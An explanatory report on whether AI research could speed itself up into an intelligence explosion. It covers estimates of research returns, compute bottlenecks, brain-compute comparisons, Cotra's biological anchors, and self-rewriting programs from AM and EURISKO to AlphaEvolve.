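| Graphics chips used for AI, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

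The first five estimates come from Epoch AI. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compared a 28 per cent yearly gain in efficiency with growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States. They advise treating the result with particular caution. Davidson's figure for chips comes from earlier work and uses research spending.

These numbers are compatible with a well-known finding in economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the conclusion that steady progress in such industries requires ever more research effort. The basic model already includes these diminishing returns, which critics of the intelligence explosion often bring up. With a constant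 team of human researchers, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, so progress slows at every value of r. At r = 5, the figure for graphics chips, each doubling requires 15 per cent more research than the one before, and after twenty doublings the next one requires 16 times as much as the first. Chip designers kept pace because companies hired more of them. This finding is a good reason to reject any forecast in which research never gets harder, but an explosion requires only that the difficulty grows more slowly than the supply of researchers.

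Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates by judgement. Better scaffolds, fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double r. New abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. But human researchers had a growing supply of hardware throughout the period, and allowing for fixed hardware lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while if r is 2, a first doubling of six months leads to infinity in under two years.

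Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with plausible values on both sides of 1. Ho and Whitfill also consider the data on both research effort and results very imperfect. Counting researchers, for example, gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a major technique.

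In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. A reader commenting on the paper on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one key estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. The same worry applies to any single value of r. The data rule out neither an explosion nor a fade, since reasonable estimates of r include both 0.7 and 1.2.

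### Experiments need hardware

An AI researcher who thinks of a better training method has to try it out, usually by training at least a small model, and the trial takes up chips. In the basic model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research even though they all share the same chips. A more cautious model treats labour and computing as separate inputs. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes this formula for progress in algorithms:

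speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With a labour exponent of 0.55, making research 1.7 times as fast with the same chips takes 1.7^(1/0.55), or about 2.6, times the starting labour. Redwood Research offers the exponents as a guess and also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 plausible, which would require 2.1 and 5.9 times the starting labour, respectively.

Doubling "labour" here means that the same employees do everything twice as fast, which Redwood Research expects to help much more than hiring twice as many employees. The extra AI researchers in the basic model are more like new hires, so the formula probably overstates how much they help.

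In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, guesses that overall research would go twice as fast once individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. That also implies an exponent of 0.55, though both estimates are guesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because about 70 per cent of American research spending goes on labour, and a company that divides its budget efficiently will spend on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. But AI companies spend unusually heavily on computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would suggest an exponent near the bottom of Redwood Research's range.

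The exponent matters a great deal for an explosion. If labour grows with A while compute stays fixed, research speeds up only in proportion to A^0.55, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 1.22 times as long as the one before, and the explosion in the earlier example turns into a fade. (Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 already allows for fixed hardware, so applying the exponent to it would count the same problem twice.)

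Even this formula lets enough labour make up for any shortage of chips. Other models don't. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula that covers all the cases, with labour L and compute K, is:

speed of research = (0.45 × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.55 × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Redwood Research formula. Labour easily replaces compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, adding labour alone cannot raise the speed past a ceiling. At σ = 0.5 and fixed compute, the ceiling is 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times the original speed. At σ = 0, extra labour does not increase speed without extra compute.

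| Speed-up at fixed compute | Labour needed, σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.4 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 2-fold | 3 times | 3.5 times | 11 times |
| 10-fold | 22 times | 66 times | impossible |

The three cases are fairly close together for small speed-ups, so a company could see its research go 1.7 times as fast and still have little idea whether a tenfold speed-up was possible.

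*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, so a large rise in compute per employee would suggest that one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu first counted raw compute and found σ = 2.58, which would make the two easy to substitute. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments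 at all.

The two results lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs only r > 1, as in the basic model. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if better algorithms make ideas so much easier to find that a human team of constant size would also produce explosive progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact ratio doesn't affect the results, but a change in it over time would distort both. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments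 never changed. In a later paper with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu describe their findings as inconclusive.

The disagreement is about what AI researchers would need to test. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, any researcher with a laptop could do experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could also check their code for errors before running it, and stop an experiment as soon as they had the result they needed.

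Whitfill and Wu's second specification shows the weak point in the first of these arguments. If researchers have to test ideas on models near the frontier, better algorithms make both the frontier model and the experiments more powerful, but the number of experiments stays the same. There is some evidence that scale matters. Gundlach and colleagues (2025, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues) estimated that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Perhaps many discoveries help only when there is enough compute to exploit them, in which case progress on fixed hardware would eventually stop. Or perhaps researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected ever larger computers, and would have found different ones if their hardware had been fixed. The historical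 record can't distinguish between these explanations, because compute grew the whole time.

The time needed for training also sets a minimum length for each generation. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold improvement, for example, it might cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it, and fifty years leaves room for considerable delay.

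### When AI does only part of the research

The basic model starts when AI can do all the research. Until then, the work that only humans can do limits the pace. If AI does 90 per cent of a project instantly and people do the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed, the project goes ten times as fast. Running more copies of the AI makes no further difference, but an AI that can do 99 per cent of the work raises the limit to a hundred times.

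*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model. One quantity measures how much more research AI can do with a given amount of compute as technology improves, and another measures how much the same improvement shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour.

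AI may also improve some parts of its own software far more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the total computation. If AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that one's computation to zero would only halve the total. Efficiency would double and then stop rising, which they call a growth spurt.

They also separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. A program can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but a test of business judgement may take years. Improvement in narrow abilities could therefore speed up without the same happening to broad ones, although some of the gains might spill over, for instance if they included a method of learning from far fewer examples.

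### A calibration from 2026

The economics paper by Cunningham and colleagues tries to put numbers on the whole loop. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. That is a weaker condition than an explosion to infinity. It holds if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

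- **The return to research.** This plays the part of r in the basic model. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year on one estimate, and staff and experimental compute also grew about threefold a year, so the authors set the return at 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency.** They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, a single score combined from many benchmarks. Across past models, doubling the training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
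- **The response of research effort to capability.** This is how much more research a company gets done when its best model gains one point. They found almost no direct evidence for it.

They calculated that the third quantity would have to be about 15 per cent more research effort per point. In the basic model, a return of 1 means that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, and 4.5 points at about 15 per cent each roughly double it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model had raised the company's research productivity by 15 per cent.

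The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure uses the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. It assumes no benefit from AI at the start and a fourfold gain in productivity at the end, the gain Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. That comes to about 9 per cent a point, so the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In the basic model, 9 per cent a point would make each doubling take about 1.35 times as long as the last, much as in the r = 0.7 example.

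The paper calls the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and the gain measures people's productivity, which is only part of research effort. If Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 is right, fourfold labour makes research only 2.1 times as fast, and the figure drops to about 5 per cent a point.

Other doubts favour acceleration. The threshold is inversely proportional to the return to research, so a return of 2 would lower it to about 8 per cent, just below the authors' estimate. That return is plausible, since one study they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would give a return of 2.1 if research inputs still tripled. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The authors think that the response is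 increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In a note that shares the paper's title, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, where they published the note, contained no revision of the estimate. The paper dates from September, before METR's November report on AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic. Its conclusion is best treated as an estimate for the period up to mid-2026, with a margin of error wide enough to include the opposite conclusion.

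The calibration also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Over a few months, a modeller can reasonably ignore this loop and treat hardware as fixed, but over fifty years it could matter more than anything a program does to its own code. Cunningham and colleagues show how to add the loop to their condition, though they would need estimates of five more quantities to use the result. More hardware would relieve many of the bottlenecks, as long as the economy could pay for it and people would accept it. According to a report Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

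## Comparing computers with the brain

Revenue from better AI can buy more chips, but forecasters still need to know how much computing human-level intelligence would require. The human brain is the only working example, so the traditional method is to estimate how fast it computes and predict when computers will be as fast. Estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^21 operations per second. Most of that billionfold range comes from a few assumptions.

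### Scaling up the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do some of the same work. He set out the calculation in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008):

1. The retina divides the image into about a million tiny regions and checks each one for an edge or a movement about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
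2. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina. Multiplying gives 7.5 × 10^13, which Moravec rounds up to 10^14 instructions per second.

The third step assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he originally scaled by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. Ralph Merkle also scaled by neurons in *Brain limits*, but his figures for the number in the brain ranged from 10^10 to 10^12, so his answer ranged from 10^12 to 10^14.

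The second step assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objects that it does a lot more, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the signals of real retinal cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers, and the networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

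Moravec knew that his estimate was too low for a faithful simulation. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), he calculated that the estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate one. His estimate was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

### Counting the brain's signals

Kurzweil's figure is a hundred times higher. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, he estimated that reproducing what each region of the brain does would take about 10^16 calculations per second, and that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19.

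Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The method he trusts most also works from individual signals. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across connections called synapses. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes cross them and by the amount of arithmetic needed to model each spike's effect. Kurzweil's detailed simulation uses the same three quantities, so readers can compare the two estimates quantity by quantity.

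| Quantity | Kurzweil's detailed simulation | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the brain | 10^14 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Signals per connection per second | 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Operations per signal | 1,000 | 1 to 100 |
| Operations per second | 10^19 | 10^13 to 10^17 |

They roughly agree about the anatomy, but Kurzweil assumes that signals are at least a hundred times as frequent and each takes at least ten times as much arithmetic. Other modelling choices could raise the total further. One very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. But if many neurons do redundant work, modelling each one is wasteful, and even 10^13 FLOP/s could be too high.

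Carlsmith checks his range against the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The program EfficientNet-B2 classifies an image with about 10^9 FLOP, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. His middle case assumes that matching human performance would take a hundred times as much computation and that the task uses between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000 of the brain, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls some of these inputs "very made-up", and the agreement with his other method is weak support at best.

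Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. In the full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low figures.

An estimate of the brain's computing power may show how much is enough to match its abilities, but not the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build such a bridge, but a cleverer engineer might use far fewer.

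### When computers passed the mark

Supercomputers passed all the central estimates years ago, and single chips have passed some of them.

| Estimate | Operations per second | First supercomputer past it | First AI chip to reach about that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Nvidia V100, 2017 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | Roadrunner, 2008 | Nvidia H100, 2022 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | K computer, 2011 | not reached by Nvidia's B200 |
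| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10^17 | Summit, 2018 | not reached by Nvidia's B200 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, the chip speeds here are for 16-bit arithmetic, and Moravec counted instructions instead of FLOP.

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that became widely available in 2025, does a little over 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and costs roughly $35,000. At that price, the chips alone cost about $1,600 for Moravec's brain-equivalent speed, $16,000 for Carlsmith's best guess and $1.6 million for the top of his main range. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The prediction was right about speed, since a good gaming card from 2022 reaches 10^14 FLOP/s. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a speed of 10^16 by about 2023, but it still cost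 50 to 100 times that much, even with gaming cards.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 10^14 synapses. A B200 chip has about 0.19 terabytes of fast memory. By Moravec's figures, one chip therefore has more than twenty times the brain's speed but only about a five-hundredth of its memory. Storing 100 terabytes in fast memory would take over 500 chips, which cost about $18 million. Cheaper, slower memory would hold the data, but the processor would be idle much of the time while the data loaded.

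The largest clusters have both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips, as the leading system of March 2025. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, it had the speed of about 200,000 brains on Carlsmith's best guess. The study also found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. If that continued, the leading system would pass 10^21 FLOP/s around the end of 2026. Carlsmith thinks that speed is very unlikely to be too low to match one brain.

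### Running a program and training one

In machine learning, producing a program takes far more computing than using it once, because a computer has to run the model on huge numbers of examples to set its weights. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Running speed is measured in FLOP per second, and training compute in total FLOP.

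Moravec had already noted in 1998 that each animal has to learn for itself, while one robot can copy what another has learned. He imagined factories training robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, then copying the results into every robot.

Training a model can also be roughly compared with human learning. A brain that does 10^15 operations per second does about 10^24 in its first 32 years. According to Epoch AI, Google trained PaLM, its 2022 large language model, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than twice the brain's total, but PaLM was not human-level AI. The model may have learned less from each operation than a child does, and a child's brain also starts with what evolution built into it.

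### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, turned such comparisons into a forecast. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. By this she meant one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The Epoch AI summary sets out her method:

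1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a probability.
2. Reserve 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.
3. Project how much compute a developer could afford in each later year, allowing for better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets.
4. Combine the two to get the probability that a developer could afford the training by any given date.

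| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | a brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
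| Long-horizon network | feedback after days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime median is about 10,000 times the 10^24 calculated above. Cotra raised it because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because the lower figures implied that AI systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

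The three network anchors carry most of the weight. They rest on a simple product:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the computing the model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra based F on the brain's speed. D is the number of examples the model needs, which she estimated from its number of parameters using trends in existing networks. H, the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. That may be a few seconds of reading for a true-or-false question about a sentence, but it could be years for a business plan. Cotra considered values from one second to 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, and named H as her largest source of uncertainty.

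To project what developers could afford, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the richest country. She estimated about an 8 per cent chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100, and gave 2050 as her median. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090 and her aggressive ones to 2040.

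### Where the 2050 date went wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, concludes that Cotra was right about most of the inputs but that her predicted date now looks about twenty years too late. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Compute for the largest training runs had grown about 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these multiplied "effective compute" by about 10.7 a year, while Cotra's model had assumed about 3.6.

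The effect of that difference is easy to calculate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10^23 FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would cover that distance in about 21 years, by 2041. At 10.7-fold a year it would take about 11, which gives 2031. (Cotra's full model gives a later date than 2041 partly because it has growth slowing down and puts weight on higher anchors.)

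Most of the error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had based it mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she doubted that progress on narrow benchmarks would carry over fully to a transformative model. She had also said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

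When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into a later version of the model, the date moved to 2030. The compute requirement is still a guess, so this result doesn't independently confirm the date. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* replies to the retrospective that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That verdict is premature too, since no one can measure the requirement until somebody trains such a model. But the reply is right that a good forecast of growth can't make up for a bad estimate of the requirement. Cotra's anchors span thirteen factors of ten, a range that would take about thirteen years to cover even at 10.7-fold growth a year.

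In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 because she had come to think that a model able to automate most of AI research would be enough, since it would speed up work on everything else. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote that her January forecasts of software ability for the year felt much too conservative a month later. She put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10 per cent and thought it a lot more likely within three or five years. She based these forecasts on the results of AI systems on software tasks, not on anything about the brain.

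### How long compute can keep growing

Training compute is growing 3.6-fold a year. That rate can't last even twenty years, and certainly not fifty, which would multiply training compute by more than 10^27.

*Electricity.* Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, and Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. If that trend held, the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. By about 2038 it would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2024. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projects slower growth for data centres of all kinds, from an estimated 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, to about 945 in 2030. Power companies can supply that much, but they can't supply a single site whose demand doubles every year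 for another decade.

The hardware cost of the leading system has also doubled every year. Colossus's chips and other hardware cost about $7 billion, and on Epoch AI's trend the leading system would cost $200 billion by 2030. If the cost kept doubling, it would exceed the present annual output of the world economy before 2040. Cotra's limit on spending, 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP, is now about $300 billion for the United States. A developer could exceed that limit if AI earned enough, but the trend would then last only a few years longer.

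AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. New factories take years to build, so a shortage could slow growth for several years, but it seems unlikely to last fifty.

*Chip physics.* By Landauer's principle, a computer must spend a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit of information. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer with the brain's power supply of 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^19 with multiplier circuits like today's. A B200 does about 4.5 × 10^13 for every 20 watts it uses. The limit for present circuit designs is therefore about 200,000 times the B200's efficiency. Engineers will probably meet practical obstacles such as leaking current and heat long before they reach it.

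Compute can keep growing as chips improve, even after budgets and power stop growing so fast. If its price kept halving every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, a fixed budget would buy about a million times as much after fifty years. In her model, prices level off after roughly that much improvement.

Whether this would be enough depends on the anchor. With B200 chips, a training run of 10^32 FLOP would use about five months of the world's electricity supply, and one of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would use about 130 years' worth. Chips a thousand times as efficient would cut the second figure to about seven weeks. A training run at the evolution anchor would use about 2,000 years of the world's electricity even at the limit for present circuit designs. Better algorithms can reduce all these requirements, and if the true figure is near the upper anchors, meeting the fifty-year deadline depends almost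 completely on such algorithms.

### Whether brain-level speed is enough

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005, but no human-level AI appeared then or for many years afterwards. Raw speed therefore can't be enough, unless the brain is much faster than the central estimates. Moravec said in 2008 that his view might fail if computers matched the brain's power but still couldn't do some things that people or animals can. Researchers would then have to find out what ability the computers lacked. He saw no evidence of any such missing ability.

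He also had a reasonable explanation for the delay. In 1998 he wrote that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available, so AI research would have to wait for cheap computing. By that reasoning, the important date is around 2017, when a single chip reached 10^14 FLOP/s. Language models that could write useful code followed within about five years.

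That timing fits the idea that a great deal of computing is necessary in practice, as does Epoch AI's point that researchers had proposed many of the successful methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. But researchers also improved the algorithms and collected far more data during the same years, so the timing can't show how much of the progress came from faster chips, or that computers needed to match the brain's speed.

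The hardware claim is therefore probably already true, at least for running a human-level program, and it was true for well-funded laboratories long before AI could do useful research. Evidence for the research claim has to come from what programs can do, including how far they can improve their own code.

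## Experiments with programs that rewrite programs

Since the 1970s, programmers have been writing programs that change their own rules. The early ones improved quickly and then stalled. Later systems, which use a language model to write the changes, have improved further, but people still supply the model and the test used to decide which changes to keep.

### AM and EURISKO

AM, Lenat's program for finding mathematical concepts, appeared in 1976. It started with some ideas from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for proposing new concepts and deciding which to pursue (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983).

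*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces how AM reached the prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic made the overlap into a new concept. AM found that some factorisations were pairs, collected these and looked at which numbers had them, which led to the concept of a prime. Another heuristic restricted a known operation to an interesting special case. AM used it to add primes together, found that the sums were the even numbers, and so arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

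After this promising start, AM stopped producing good results. Lenat first thought it lacked heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. He wrote EURISKO to find them by exploring heuristics as another subject, using the same methods. For years, nearly all the new heuristics were useless or harmful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown said this difficulty had made it clearer why AM had worked at all, and they stressed the importance of how a program represents its concepts.

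AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering and combining these programs. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small edit to a useful definition often gives another useful definition. For example, replacing "set" with "list" turns the definition of a set of sets into that of a list of lists. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer edits produced anything meaningful. Small edits to heuristics were even less likely to work from the start, because many heuristics had conditions or actions longer than a page of code.

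Lenat dealt with this by breaking each heuristic into small labelled pieces. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO also needed one new kind of label for every seven heuristics it found.

Haase blames AM's stall partly on one heuristic, which took it from set theory to arithmetic. The heuristic replaced every item in a list with the same token, so that any list of five things became five identical tokens. Lenat saw that these lists behaved like numbers and named them accordingly. But the heuristic could recognise only a few simple patterns in lists, and the new "numbers" had no structure for it to work on, so it ran once and was never useful again. Haase concludes that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its earlier results to make new ones.

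These explanations are compatible, but neither has much experimental support. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase's partial reconstruction of the program provided some of that follow-up.

EURISKO did best in a wargame called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into design rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO won with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet. The program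 had used 1,300 hours of computing. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent.

In 500 hours of running on mathematics, the program produced about 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory.

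EURISKO could also edit its own code. It found that one of Lisp's equality tests was faster than another and substituted the faster one in parts of itself. A few of these changes helped, but most caused bugs. In the part of the project closest to the self-rewriting program of the forecasts, Lenat stored EURISKO's main control procedure in a form it could edit, hoping it would make meaningful improvements. Every attempt ended in bugs, which he attributed to the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

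### Random changes and informed ones

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist John Koza popularized genetic programming, which breeds programs from random variations. He used it to design electronic circuits, and some of the results matched designs that engineers had patented.

However, the improved circuits don't improve the procedure that breeds them, so there is no feedback. Yampolskiy expects such a search to find the easy improvements early, then fewer and smaller ones. He also thinks the search is unlikely to replace an algorithm with a fundamentally more capable one.

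An experiment with EURISKO suggests how much random mutation slows improvement. Lenat used the program to simulate animals that competed and reproduced. With random mutations, the animals hardly improved. EURISKO then found which mutations tended to work well together and made them more likely to occur together. After that, the animals improved rapidly, and a single generation could produce one with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears.

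A rule that links changes can make an improvement much more likely. Suppose an improvement needs four changes at once, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring. Random mutation will produce all four together once in 100 million attempts. If a rule links them so that one brings the other three with it, all four will occur together once in 100 attempts.

A language model learns many such links from the code in its training text. A programmer who adds an argument to a function also has to change every line that calls it, and a model trained on thousands of such changes will usually make them all together. FunSearch, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities described in *Nature* in January 2024, used a language model in this way to write variations on programs for mathematical problems. STOP, short for Self-Taught Optimizer, appeared the same year. It revises a program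 that uses a language model to generate solutions to a set of tasks, and it bases the revisions on how good those solutions are.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, searches for better programs in much the same way as genetic programming but uses language models to make the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its steps:

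1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs.
2. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model writes changes to the code.
4. A computer compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best of the correct programs go into the database, and the process returns to step 2.

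AlphaEvolve also preserves variety, for instance by keeping good programs of different lengths, because keeping only the highest scorers would soon fill the database with near-copies of one program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the model draws mostly on the better programs. Many copies of the model can work at once.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's own models.

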